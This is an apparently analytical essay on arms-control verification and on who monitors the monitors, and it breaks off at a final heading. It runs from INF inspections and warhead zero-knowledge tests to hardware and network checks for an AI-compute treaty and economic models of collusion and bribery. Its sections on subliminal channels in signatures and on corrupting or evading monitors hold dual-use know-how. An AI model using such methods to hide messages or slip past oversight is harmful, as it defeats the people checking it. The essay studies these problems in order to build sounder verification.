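The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 of them. Each also let the other station up to 30 inspectors outside one of its missile plants for up to 13 years. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, describes how the Americans watched an assembly plant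 at Votkinsk in the Ural region and the Soviets watched a former rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah. Inspectors could patrol the perimeter and watch the gates day and night, but could not enter the plant.

Votkinsk was difficult to monitor because it still assembled a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked like the banned SS-20's. The two missiles also travelled in similar canisters and railcars. But the SS-25's second stage was 3.07 metres long and the SS-20's was 2.87 metres, so Soviet negotiators proposed letting the Americans weigh, measure and scan any railcar large enough to hold a banned missile. The Americans installed an X-ray machine called CargoScan. They could also look inside a randomly chosen canister eight times a year.

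Suppose the plant shipped 80 canisters a year (an invented figure). Inspectors who opened eight at random would have only a 10% chance of finding a single hidden SS-20, but about a 67% chance of finding at least one if ten were hidden. The inspections would protect weakly against one stray missile but much better against secret mass production.

The inspectors were American, so the United States did not have to believe a Soviet official or an international agency. They stayed outside the fence and used equipment that both governments had approved, which meant the Soviet Union did not have to rely on their promises of discretion. Approval was slow, and FAS reports that a memorandum clarifying and altering the equipment and procedures came only in December 1989, 18 months after the treaty took effect.

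Each government also knew that if it obstructed the other's inspectors, its own might be obstructed in return. The United States had no lookalike missile at Magna and opened the plant only to reciprocate. American teams carried out 452 other inspections under the treaty, by FAS's count, and escorted 270 foreign teams at American sites.

START, a 1991 treaty on long-range missiles, extended the American mission at Votkinsk, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. START inspectors could also count the warheads on a missile while the host kept them covered, so the inspectors learned the number but not the design.

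Reciprocal inspection lasts only as long as both states want it, because neither can compel the other to continue. NTI's *Elimination of Their Intermediate Range and Shorter Range Missiles* reports that the United States had concerns about Russian violations of the INF Treaty by 2013. The treaty's 13 years of inspections had ended more than a decade earlier. The United States withdrew in 2019. Ritter's *Sometimes Humanity Gets it Right* notes that Russia later suspended inspections under New START, a successor to START. Other countries also had to take one government's word for what its inspectors had found, a problem that a signed record can reduce.

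### Simmons's seismic sensors

A ban on underground nuclear tests needs seismometers inside the inspected country, because small explosions are hard to detect from far away. Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989) estimates that stations would have to be 100 to 1,000 kilometres apart. Sandia, an American nuclear-weapons laboratory, built an unattended station for this purpose in the late 1970s.

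The monitor, the state that owns the sensor, fears that the host will replace the record of an explosion with a record of quiet ground. Encrypting the data would prevent this, but the host would then be relaying messages it could not read, and they might contain intelligence about nearby bases. Sending the data unencrypted would remove that worry but make forgery easy.

The Sandia mathematician Gustavus Simmons worked on this problem for years. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, describes a solution that uses one key to encrypt and a different key to decrypt:

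1. The station adds an agreed ending, such as 16 zeros, to each 48-bit reading and encrypts the result with a key that only the monitor's equipment holds.
2. The host decrypts the message with the second key, confirms that it contains only a seismic reading, and forwards the encrypted version.
3. The monitor decrypts it and accepts it only if the 16 zeros are there.

The host can read everything but cannot encrypt a false reading. If it sent a random string, the chance that the decrypted text would end in 16 binary zeros would be 1 in 65,536. With an older cipher that uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, the host could receive the key only after the message was sent, and would have to trust the monitor until then.

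Simmons then found that the monitor could cheat by secretly designing the cipher so that every reading had two valid encrypted forms, one meaning 0 and the other 1. The host would decrypt either form to the same reading and see nothing wrong. A station that sent one reading a second could smuggle out 86,400 bits a day, and 20 bits were enough to locate Northland's missile in the earlier example.

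Digital signatures can hide even more. In Taher ElGamal's scheme, everyone knows a prime number p and a base w, and the station has a secret number u. To sign a message m, it picks a random number r, computes x = wʳ mod p, and finds the y for which

m = ux + ry mod (p − 1).

("Mod" means the remainder after division.) The station sends m, x and y. To cheat, it uses a secret message in place of r. A monitor that knows u can solve the equation for r and read the message, while the host sees an ordinary valid signature. For example, let p be 23, w be 5 and u be 7. If the reading is 10 and the secret message is 9, the station sends x = 11 and y = 17. The monitor solves 10 = 7 × 11 + 17r mod 22 and recovers 9. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, and the hidden message can be as long as the open one.

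Simmons traced the discovery to a 1978 plan that would have let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in 1,000 American silos without learning which silos held them. Ten hidden bits would have been enough to identify a silo. ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) includes a reader's doubts about Simmons's account of the treaty background, and reports that the National Security Agency thought hiding bits this way would be easy to prevent in practice. Cryptographers later designed signatures that leave the signer no choices that could be used to hide a message.

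A single signature also can't settle a dispute over whether a record is genuine. If the monitor built the station and kept a copy of its key, the monitor could forge the record of an explosion and accuse the host. The host could also disown a genuine record by claiming that the monitor forged it. Simmons's 1988 paper, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, solves this by passing the data through two or more authentication channels, each belonging to a different party. A forgery then needs every party's help, so each party has to trust only the part it supplied, and an outside judge can rely on the result.

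Simmons called this a complete technical solution, but he assumed that the sensor worked and that any cheating involved only the data. If the host muffled an explosion in an underground cavity, the station would produce correctly signed records of very little shaking. Someone might also open the station and take the key. Sandia National Laboratories (2019) describes sensors in enclosures that destroy the key when they detect tampering. Each message also carries a number one higher than the last, so a missing reading leaves a gap in the numbering.

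### Confirming a warhead without seeing it

If two states agree to dismantle nuclear warheads, an inspector must confirm that each object to be dismantled is a real warhead. The radiation that would prove this also reveals how the warhead is made, which the host will not allow. Simmons faced the same conflict, except that with warheads even a genuine reading contains the secret.

An information barrier lets the device see more than the inspector does:

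1. The host places the warhead, in a closed container, next to a radiation detector.
2. The detector records the energies of the gamma rays, which reveal the material inside.
3. A simple computer compares the measurement with an agreed standard, for example that the object contains plutonium of the purity used in weapons.
4. A green light shows a pass and a red light shows a fail.
5. The device erases the measurement.

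British and Norwegian scientists have built a prototype inspection device together. Such a device has to satisfy both states, because the host fears a hidden transmitter and the inspector fears a hidden switch that always turns on the green light. According to Cankaya's working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, researchers have spent three decades trying to make electronics that both sides in a nuclear treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

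*Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* describes a device called the Red Box that signs data from monitoring equipment and gives them to the host. The host can black out sensitive parts before passing the rest to the inspector, and the signature still shows that the remaining data are genuine. But because the host chooses what to black out, the two sides have to agree in advance how much it may remove.

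The physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed avoiding electronic measurement of the secret altogether. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), they adapted an idea from cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their method compares a submitted warhead with one that both sides accept as genuine:

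1. The inspector picks a warhead at random from a missile on duty, and both sides guard it as the reference. The host is unlikely to have put fakes on its working missiles.
2. The host secretly works out how many neutrons each detector would count behind a genuine warhead. It subtracts each figure from a fixed total and loads the detector with the difference. It prepares several such sets.
3. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind the reference and which goes behind the submitted warhead.
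4. Operators fire neutrons through both objects, and the detectors add the new counts to the ones already loaded.
5. The inspector reads the totals. If both warheads are genuine, every detector shows about the fixed total.

Suppose the total is 1,000. If 300 neutrons pass through a thick part of a genuine warhead, the host loads the detector behind it with 700. If 800 pass through a thin part, the host loads that detector with 200. Both detectors end near 1,000, so the inspector cannot tell thick from thin. If the host has replaced some uranium with a lighter metal and 400 neutrons get through the thick part, the detector shows about 1,100. Random variation is about 32 either way, so an excess of 100 stands out. The host gives the loaded counts the same random variation as real ones, so the scatter reveals nothing about the warhead either.

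A dishonest host could prepare one set of detectors to suit the reference and another to suit a fake. But the inspector would assign the sets at random, so they would be the wrong way round half the time. If the two sides repeated the test five times with new sets, the host would have a 1 in 32 chance of escaping detection.

The detectors can be tubes of gel in which neutrons leave visible bubbles, so there is no computer to rig. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested the idea in 2016 on arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes, which are much easier to test than warheads. The method also protects the secret only when the test succeeds. If an honest host places a genuine warhead slightly out of line, the uneven totals will reveal something about its shape.

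### Picking one device out of ten

When a check does need electronics, random selection can reassure both sides. The host builds ten identical devices, so it need not fear that the inspector has hidden a transmitter in them. The inspector picks one at random to use and takes the other nine away to dismantle and check for tampering. The host keeps the device that was used, because it may have recorded secrets.

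A host that has rigged one device escapes detection only if the inspector picks that one, a chance of 1 in 10. If it has rigged two or more, at least one is always among the nine not picked. A host that rigs one device before each of three visits has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping detection all three times.

This arithmetic assumes that dismantling a device always reveals any alteration. If each alteration has only a 50% chance of being found, independently of the others, a single rigged device escapes detection 55% of the time. A host that rigged all ten would almost certainly be caught, because the inspector would have to miss all nine alterations in the dismantled devices. But as with sampling chips, the method fails against an alteration that the test can never reveal, so it suits devices simple enough for the inspector to understand every part.

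### Six layers for AI

Baker and colleagues apply the same principle to AI. Each of their six layers of verification could in theory establish compliance by itself.

| Layer | Whom Southland relies on | What exists | What is missing or untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip maker | Secure boot and attestation on commercial chips | Features that withstand a state |
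| Taps on the cables between chips | Whoever builds and guards the taps | Network taps in other industries | Taps for AI clusters, and software that checks traffic against declared work |
| Sensors for power use and similar signals | Whoever builds and guards the sensors | Ordinary meters | Reliable estimates of the power each job should use, and tests that catch faked records |
| Whistleblower programmes | Northland's staff | Programmes in other fields | Evidence that staff would speak out against their own government |
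| Interviews with staff | Interviewers who can spot lies | Interviews in other inspections | A reliable way to detect trained liars |
| National intelligence | Southland's own agencies | Agencies already at work | Evidence that other states could check |

The two states could add the taps and sensors to existing data centres without waiting for better chips, because the devices sit outside the chips. Both states would vet the designs. A tap copies the data passing between AI chips so that a separate computer can look for work that Northland did not declare. A power meter can show that chips were busy during hours that Northland has not accounted for. Analysing the data safely also requires small groups of computers that both states have secured.

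Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. Nothing public as of late 2026 shows an effort on that scale, so a treaty signed now would depend mainly on staff and intelligence agencies for its first few years. Baker and colleagues think those layers could provide some assurance with little preparation, but cannot say how effective the layers would be.

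### One shared device or two separate ones

Proposals differ on whether both states should rely on the same device. Baker and colleagues hope that open designs and joint inspection can produce a device both can trust. In a draft, Cankaya advises researchers to give up on shared processors, citing the long failure to make them for nuclear treaties, and recommends that each state use its own computer and that the two compare results.

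The draft builds on the gateway that sends out hashes of a data centre's traffic. It adds a way to check the data behind those hashes:

1. Southland selects some hashes at random and sends its request over a one-way optical link. The sending end has a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving end has a sensor but no laser.
2. Northland supplies the original data to a sealed room inside its own data centre. The room contains one computer that Southland trusts and another that Northland trusts.
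3. Each computer checks the data against the hashes, reruns the work and decides whether it was allowed.
4. A result leaves the room only if the two computers agree. If they disagree, the states investigate.

Rerunning an AI model takes powerful chips that both states may distrust. A small trusted computer can therefore give the powerful chip the inputs but withhold the answer that Northland claims it got. A corrupted chip would then have no answer to copy.

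Both states still have to inspect the parts that steer the light. The simplest splitter is two strands of glass fibre fused together, so it has no logic to corrupt, and either side can remove a splitter without notice and take it to a laboratory. This is a large improvement on scanning a processor with a hundred layers. But as with the gateway, guards or cameras must keep data from leaving by any other route.

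Much of the equipment already exists. Stock exchanges and telephone companies use network taps, and researchers have built hardware that computes hashes very quickly, although the draft's author knows of no commercial version. Sealing thousands of existing server racks against hidden cables is less familiar. Training a model is also harder to check than using it to answer questions, because the chips in a training run exchange far more data.

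Computers also make errors by accident, such as when a stray particle flips a bit, and a cheating state could blame a real violation on such a fault. A rigged device can also leak one bit each time it deliberately causes a disagreement. The draft proposes that the states agree beforehand how many faults to tolerate and how to investigate any beyond that number. The number would be a guess until someone has run the system long enough to learn its normal error rate.

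For a treaty between rivals, separate computers seem better than a shared device if the task is small enough to run twice. Two hostile laboratories would both have to be satisfied that a shared device contains no flaw, whereas each state already has some way of judging its own computer.

### Chips that obey several parties

A tap can report a violation but cannot prevent one. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes building the limit into the equipment. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, much simpler processor that controls everything going in and out. This processor could block training jobs above the cap, or stop the chip from connecting to more than a set number of others. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the processor would erase its secrets and blow tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently.

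Anyone could examine the design, and the secure processor would send no reports without the owner's permission. The rules would be in its firmware, which could be updated only if enough authorised parties, such as three out of five, signed the new version, so no single government or company could order a shutdown. Chips might need an update every three months to keep running, so that an owner could not avoid a new rule by not installing the update.

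Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but not that it can be secure enough without making chips too slow or expensive. In 2024 they were building a proof of concept from ordinary parts for less than $5,000 a unit, without trying to meet the full security requirements. They expected the research to take several years. Southland should therefore treat these guarantees as a research programme. The secure processor is also the kind of shared device that Cankaya's draft rejects, although a simple one, and someone would have to watch the factory that makes it.

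### What independence is worth

Suppose three layers each miss 30% of violations. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss the same violation is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, so together they catch more than 97%.

Now suppose there is also a 10% chance of a common-cause failure, meaning one event or weakness that defeats all three at once. The chance of missing a violation becomes

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.027 = 0.124,

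or 12.4%, more than four times as high. Adding three more layers of the same quality would reduce it only to 10.1%, because the common cause would defeat those as well. Halving the chance of a common cause would reduce it to 7.6% with the original three. Once Southland has a few layers, it gains more by finding what they share than by buying another.

Several causes are likely in an AI treaty:

- Northland does the forbidden work at a hidden site. Taps, sensors and chip reports from known data centres would all be accurate and useless.
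- The taps, the sensors and the computers that analyse their data contain processors from one factory, or the same piece of software.
- One AI model reads the results from every layer and overlooks the same kind of violation in each.
- One official controls the budget or the final report for all the inspectors.
- Northland threatens its engineers' families, which silences whistleblowers and interviewees together.
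- Northland closes its borders to inspectors, and every layer that needs access to the site ends on the same day.

Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", which is true of the technology, but the threat to families shows that the two layers involving staff are less independent than they look. National intelligence is probably the most valuable addition to the devices, because it doesn't need Northland's permission, doesn't rely on the same equipment, and can search for hidden sites.

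Adding layers also produces more false alarms. If each of three layers wrongly raises an alarm in 5% of inspections, at least one will raise a false alarm in 14% of them. Southland could respond only when two of the three raise an alarm, which would reduce false alarms to 0.7%. But then the chance of missing a violation would rise from 2.7% to 21.6%, even if the layers' failures had no common cause. Southland would do better to start an inquiry after one alarm and require two before accusing Northland.

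### What a veto costs

Requiring several parties to approve a shutdown makes it harder to abuse, but also lets them block a justified one. Suppose five parties can sign a shutdown order, and each independently has a 10% chance of agreeing to an abusive order and a 20% chance of refusing a justified one.

| Signatures needed | Chance that an abusive order succeeds | Chance that a justified order fails |
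|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 6% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

Requiring all five signatures nearly eliminates abuse but blocks two-thirds of justified shutdowns. With these figures, requiring three is a reasonable compromise, but only if the parties decide separately. If three of them are allies who always vote together, an abusive order succeeds 10% of the time and a justified one fails 20% of the time. Southland should therefore count allies who vote together as a single signatory.

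If Northland's signature were required, it could block action against itself, as with design C's off switch. Excluding its signature would solve that, but Northland might then refuse to join a treaty that let its rivals switch off its data centres.

Regular updates also give a veto to any group large enough to withhold approval. By refusing to sign, it could shut down everyone's chips, as a chip maker could by withholding licences. Petrie and colleagues suggest letting chips return permanently to a minimal set of rules, such as a limit on how many may work together. That would protect owners from a forced shutdown, but it would also let Northland escape any stricter rule by returning its chips to the minimum.

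A veto over a report can do less damage than a veto over a penalty. In Cankaya's design, Northland could program its computer to disagree whenever Southland's found a violation. This veto would stop any result from leaving the room, but the disagreement would start an investigation.

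## What keeps the last enforcer honest

If an investigation found that Northland had cheated, someone would still have to decide how to respond. The last enforcer, meaning whoever makes the final decision, has no superior to punish it for taking a bribe, abusing its power or doing nothing. Locke disagreed with Hobbes that people should accept this danger. Economists have since asked what could make the last enforcer behave without a superior.

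### Moves that the rules forbid

Economists often model a set of rules as a game and look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice. Some call such an equilibrium self-enforcing because nobody has a reason to deviate. Hurwicz disagreed in his Nobel lecture because this reasoning compares each choice only with others that the rules allow, while people play what he called the true game, which also includes illegal moves.

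Suppose a treaty lets an enforcer inspect either thoroughly, for a payoff of 5, or briefly, for a payoff of 4. Thorough inspection is its best legal choice. But if it could get 8 by taking a bribe, the treaty's rules alone would not keep it honest. Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, gives the example of chess players, who could grab the opponent's king at any moment but don't because it would damage their reputation outside the game.

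Hurwicz counts enforcement as successful when players prefer legal moves to illegal ones. He thinks it too strict to require this regardless of what others do, since a normally law-abiding person may gain nothing by staying honest when everyone else cheats. Myerson therefore requires only that each player prefer legal moves when they expect the others to play legally too.

On this weaker definition, the same situation can support many sets of rules, and shared expectations determine which one holds. Anyone could write a rival constitution, but each official expects the others to treat acting on it as treason. An enforcer's honesty therefore depends partly on what it expects its colleagues to do, so Southland cannot judge that honesty from the enforcer's character and salary alone.

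### Where the regress can stop

Some enforcement needs no guard. Hurwicz mentions parking-lot devices that slash the tyres of drivers who leave by the wrong exit, and a custom of leaving culprits without a boat on an island too far out to swim from. He thought such physical means were perhaps the least important. They only partly suit AI limits. The tamper-proof enclosures that Petrie and colleagues propose would enforce a rule mechanically, but people would write the rule and sign its updates.

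The regress can also stop at someone who prefers to follow the rules. Hurwicz calls such people "intervenors". Their ethics rule out corruption, and they have enough power, money or respect to discourage it in others. He thought they were rare but existed, and gave the example of judges who honestly try to apply the constitution. Southland would have difficulty recognising one, since an official who has refused every bribe so far might still accept a larger one.

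Voters can keep police supervisors honest if the supervisors are elected. Voters suffer when the police are corrupt, and they can remove supervisors who tolerate corruption. The next supervisor may then stay honest out of self-interest. No one in this arrangement goes unwatched, because the police also watch the voters. But Northland and Southland have no common electorate, and each state's voters might reward their government for cheating the other.

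Ambition sometimes leads even unelected officials to act against corruption. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Higher judicial officials, who were not elected, set up a sting that led to arrests. The sting advanced their careers and protected them from blame. But several layers of supervision had failed before anyone had a reason to investigate.

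Hurwicz also suggests a circle of guards. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. If watching always makes the watched person honest, three guards are enough.

### When the guards collude

The circle fails if the guards can make a deal. Guard 1 could steal a treasure worth 90 and give each of the others 30. All three would gain, and nobody outside the circle would be watching. If guard 3 refused his share, guard 1 could threaten to accuse him falsely. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, calls the circle vulnerable because each guard indirectly controls his own monitor.

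He then proves a result about a chain, in which a new monitor checks each accusation:

1. Someone may commit a crime, and the first monitor may investigate at a cost, or save the cost and guess.
2. If the first monitor makes an accusation, a second monitor checks whether he had evidence for it. A third checks any accusation that the second makes, and so on.
3. A monitor who finds wrongdoing can hide it in exchange for a payment from the person he has caught.

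To prevent that deal, the reward for reporting must be at least as large as the fine the accused would avoid. But a large reward tempts a monitor to invent an accusation, so the fine for inventing one must be larger than the reward, and the next monitor's reward must be at least as large as that fine. If the next monitor always investigates honestly and detects 80% of invented accusations, each reward must be at least 25% larger than the one before. If the first monitor's reward is $10,000, the 11th monitor's must be at least about $93,000 and the 21st's about $867,000.

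No society can pay ever larger rewards. Once some monitor down the chain has no reason to be honest, the one before him can lie safely, and so can each earlier monitor, back to the first. Strulovici concludes that honest monitoring is impossible if monitors care only about money, neighbouring monitors can make deals with each other, and rewards are capped.

This proof covers chains, not Hurwicz's circle. It also assumes that guardians have no ethics at all, and Strulovici takes it as evidence of how much institutions need ethical people. He adds that two or more monitors at each step might make collusion harder, though they would have to agree on what they had found. This gives Southland a reason to prefer rival inspectors working side by side to many layers of supervisors.

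### Buying or frightening the supervisor

Two people are enough for collusion. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985; journal version 1986), Tirole studies an owner who hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the job is easier than the worker claims. He can hide the proof but cannot fabricate it. If disclosure would cost the worker 100, the worker will pay up to 100 for silence, so the owner must offer the supervisor at least that much for the proof. Supervision may then cost the owner more than it saves.

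Southland's inspectors would likewise need a reward that matched what their silence was worth to Northland. The reward can be smaller if bribes are hard to deliver. If hiding the money wastes half of it, a reward of 50 is enough to counter a bribe that costs the worker 100. Bank reporting rules and limits on what inspectors may do after leaving the job can therefore help, even if they never expose a bribe.

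The supervisor may also be paid in advance not to look. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) distinguish agreeing to misreport a finding from agreeing to stop looking. They show that an employer can sometimes ignore the risk of the second kind of deal, if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. In a treaty, a deal not to look may be harder to expose than a deal to misreport, because the inspector has no hidden finding for anyone to discover later.

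A bound actor can also use threats, which it doesn't have to carry out if they work. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) considers an official who can retaliate against anyone likely to have reported him. If investigators act only on complaints, every investigation reveals that someone complained. The paper therefore proposes that investigators sometimes act without a complaint and sometimes ignore one.

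For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineer in Northland has complained about a site. Inspectors visit 60% of the sites with a complaint and 20% of those without. When inspectors arrive, Northland can be only 25% sure that the engineer complained, compared with 100% if they visited only in response to complaints. Retaliation would then usually punish someone who had said nothing, which gives employees less reason to stay silent. The drawback is that inspectors ignore 40% of complaints and visit many compliant sites.

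### Testing the monitor in secret

A monitor may also not bother to check. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010, final version 2012) begins with a restaurant owner, Ann, who pays Bob to check each night that the cash in the till matches the bills. A bonus for reporting a mismatch would encourage him to invent one. With a fixed wage, he would have no reason to lie, but he could also skip the count and still be paid.

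In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob can't know which report will earn his wage unless he counts.

Rahman's main example has a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson. Watching Friday takes effort worth 1 to Robinson. The employer usually tells Friday to work but sometimes secretly tells him to shirk, and pays Robinson only if his report matches the instruction. If the employer tells Friday to work 80% of the time, Robinson earns 1/0.8 = 1.25 for correctly reporting work and 1/0.2 = 5 for correctly reporting shirking. The payoffs below include the 1 he saves by resting instead of watching.

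| What Robinson does | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Watches and reports truthfully | 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 5 = 2 |
| Rests and always reports work | 1 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 2 |
| Rests and always reports shirking | 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2 |

At these rates Robinson is indifferent. If the employer raises both payments by 10%, watching earns him 2.2 and resting 2.1, so he watches.

The rarer the tests, the larger Robinson's payment for catching one must be. If Friday shirks on instruction once in 100 days, Robinson must earn 100 for catching it. If Friday does so once in 1,000 days, Robinson must earn 1,000. The employer also loses Friday's work on test days. Rahman notes that instructing Friday to do something harmless instead, such as changing the colour of his socks, would avoid that loss.

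Many organisations use versions of this method. Airport authorities superimpose images of bombs on inspectors' screens, and American government investigators have smuggled nuclear material across the border to test the guards. Internal investigators have dropped wallets of marked money near police officers to see whether they would hand in all of it. The prepared records that Northland and Southland could use to test an AI monitor are similar, but those tests measure its ability, while Rahman's tests also give a monitor a reason to make an effort on ordinary days.

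Rahman argues that nobody needs to prevent a monitor from taking a shortcut that no test can reveal. A truly undetectable shortcut produces the same pattern of reports as proper monitoring, whatever the worker does, so it catches misconduct just as often.

He acknowledges the method is weak against collusion. Friday could tell Robinson his instructions, and both could then avoid work. Payments can remove Friday's reason to tell him, but cannot stop Robinson from buying the information. In the treaty, Northland would warn a corrupt inspector about every test, so that he could pass them all and ignore the real violation. The tests should therefore not require Northland's cooperation.

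An inspector who is offered a bribe also knows that the violation is real, because Northland would not pay him to ignore a test. Southland therefore has to test his honesty as well as his attention, by sending people who pose as Northland's agents and offer him bribes.

### How large a bribe the enforcer will refuse

An inspector's fear of losing V limits the bribes he will refuse, as the discussion of auditors showed. For an enforcer with a lasting position, V is the value of keeping it. Let w be its rent per period, meaning what it earns above its next best alternative. Let p be the chance that someone detects a betrayal, after which the enforcer loses its rent from the next period on. If δ is the weight it gives each period relative to the one before, the lost rent is worth

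δw + δ²w + δ³w + … = δw/(1 − δ).

An enforcer that cares only about its own gain refuses a bribe B if

p × δw/(1 − δ) ≥ B.

With w = 1, δ = 0.9 and p = 0.5, the future rent is worth 9 and the limit is 4.5. The rule behind this condition, which Myerson credits to the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler, is that an official's reward must be at least the temptation divided by the chance of discovery.

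| Weight on the next period, δ | Value of future rent | Limit if p = 0.1 | Limit if p = 0.5 | Limit if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 9.9 | 49.5 | 89.1 |

An enforcer about to retire has little future rent to lose, so its limit falls from 4.5 to 0.45 with one period left. A pension that it would forfeit for misconduct can restore the limit.

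Fake bribe offers also help. If 30% of offers are stings, an enforcer that accepts an offer has a 65% chance of losing its position (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) and only a 70% chance of keeping the money, so its limit rises from 4.5 to about 8.4.

Suppose an enforcer has refused bribes of 1, 2 and 4 over 20 years. An incorruptible enforcer would have refused them, but so would one who accepts any bribe above 4.5. If Southland initially thought the two were equally likely, it should still think so. The record shows that the enforcer can resist bribes of up to 4, but not whether it would refuse a bribe of 5.

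That is a serious problem if the prize is permanent. In Fearon's example, permanent control of a good worth 1 per period is worth 10. If Northland could gain that much by cheating, it could offer the enforcer 5 and keep the other 5. The enforcer might also expect that once Northland has won, nobody will be left who can dismiss it. In that case p is close to zero for the betrayal that matters most, however high it was for the others. The enforcer, like the bound actor, may therefore have behaved well only because it was weak.

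### Paying the enforcer enough

Southland could raise the rent. It would have to pay the enforcer 10 per period to make a bribe of 45 worth refusing, with the other figures unchanged. Myerson expects the leaders of basic political institutions to be a highly paid elite because they face large temptations and have a small chance of getting caught.

Becker and Stigler suggested recovering the cost by charging officials for their posts. An official would in effect leave a deposit and get it back on retirement if no evidence of misconduct had emerged. But Myerson points out that whoever sells the posts would gain by convicting honest officials, keeping their deposits and selling the posts again.

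His own model has a leader and a provincial governor. The leader cannot see whether the governor is corrupt but can see crises in the province, which corruption makes more frequent. If crises come once in ten years under an honest governor and three times in ten years under a corrupt one, and corruption is worth 1 a year to the governor, she must lose at least 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5 on average from each crisis to be deterred from corruption.

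The governor could also rebel. If rebellion is worth 20 to her and the leader owes her future rewards worth 28, a crisis should reduce those rewards to an average of 23. Myerson's solution is a trial with a random element, which gives her a 92% chance of keeping her post with rewards worth 25 and an 8% chance of dismissal with nothing. She agrees to come to court because the trial is worth 23 to her on average and rebellion only 20, whereas certain dismissal would make her rebel.

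A leader who puts a senior official on trial would always rather dismiss her, because he could then sell her post again. Others therefore have to watch the trial, and Myerson thinks the leader's other senior officials can do it. If he cheats one of them, the rest stop trusting his promises, and he loses the people he governs through.

This is a more convincing form of Hurwicz's circle, because the members judge one another as a group and each can see what happens to the rest. But it protects the leader's officials, who may not object if he treats outsiders badly. Southland should therefore want some of its own people among the witnesses.

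### Strong enough to take

The political scientist Barry Weingast described the basic dilemma in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* (1995). A government strong enough to protect property and enforce contracts is also strong enough to confiscate its citizens' wealth. Design C's agency, with its off switch, poses the same dilemma.

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), Weingast argues that some rulers respect limits because citizens resist together when a ruler oversteps. This resistance is hard to organise because a ruler can abuse one group and leave the others alone, or even share the proceeds with them.

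Suppose the agency demands 3 units from Southland alone. The two states can defeat the demand if both resist, but each loses 1 unit by resisting. Southland would willingly lose 1 to keep 3. Northland gains nothing today, so it helps only if it fears that it will be next. Suppose helping now would prevent a similar demand on Northland next period, and Northland gives that period a weight of 0.9. Northland should then help if it puts the chance of such a demand above 37%.

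The states can improve their chances by agreeing in advance on what counts as overstepping. A rule that the agency may never shut down a hospital's computers is more useful than one against "disproportionate" action, because a breach is easy to recognise and less likely to cause the kind of dispute Hobbes feared. Weingast thinks a constitution can help by giving citizens a common standard. A common standard still fails if the agency can disable both states before they respond, so the limits on the agency's equipment matter more than the wording of the rules.

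### Unwilling to act

An enforcer can also be honest and restrained but ineffective. Barbara Walter asked in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) why only 20% of civil wars between 1940 and 1990 ended through negotiation, compared with 55% of wars between states. She attributes the difference to a commitment problem. The two sides in a civil war usually have to disarm and form one army, and whichever disarms first may be unable to resist if the other breaks the agreement.

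Walter found that negotiations tended to succeed when an outside power agreed to protect both sides during this period, and usually failed otherwise. Outside powers may have chosen the easier cases, so the pattern does not prove that their promises caused the success. She argues that a guarantor must have its own interest in keeping the promise, enough force to punish either side, and a way to show its resolve, such as stationing troops in the country.

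The Budapest Memorandum of 1994 met few of these conditions. Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, though Moscow had kept control over launching them. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. They also promised to consult if questions arose, and to seek help from the UN Security Council if someone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, but none promised to defend it.

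Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. It stayed away from the consultations Ukraine requested in 2014, and it could veto any action by the Security Council. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions and sent weapons, but did not send troops. They arguably did everything the Budapest Memorandum required of them. The memorandum was weak because one of the parties giving assurances was also the most likely attacker, and the others had promised very little.

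The bribe condition helps explain this reluctance. Everyone can see when an enforcer fails to act, so p is 1. If acting costs more than the enforcer's future rent, which is worth 9 in the example, it will not act even if nobody bribes it. Fighting a nuclear power could cost far more than 9. Before giving anything up, Southland should ask exactly what the enforcer has promised to do, what that would cost, and why the enforcer would accept that cost.

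### Punishment by the community

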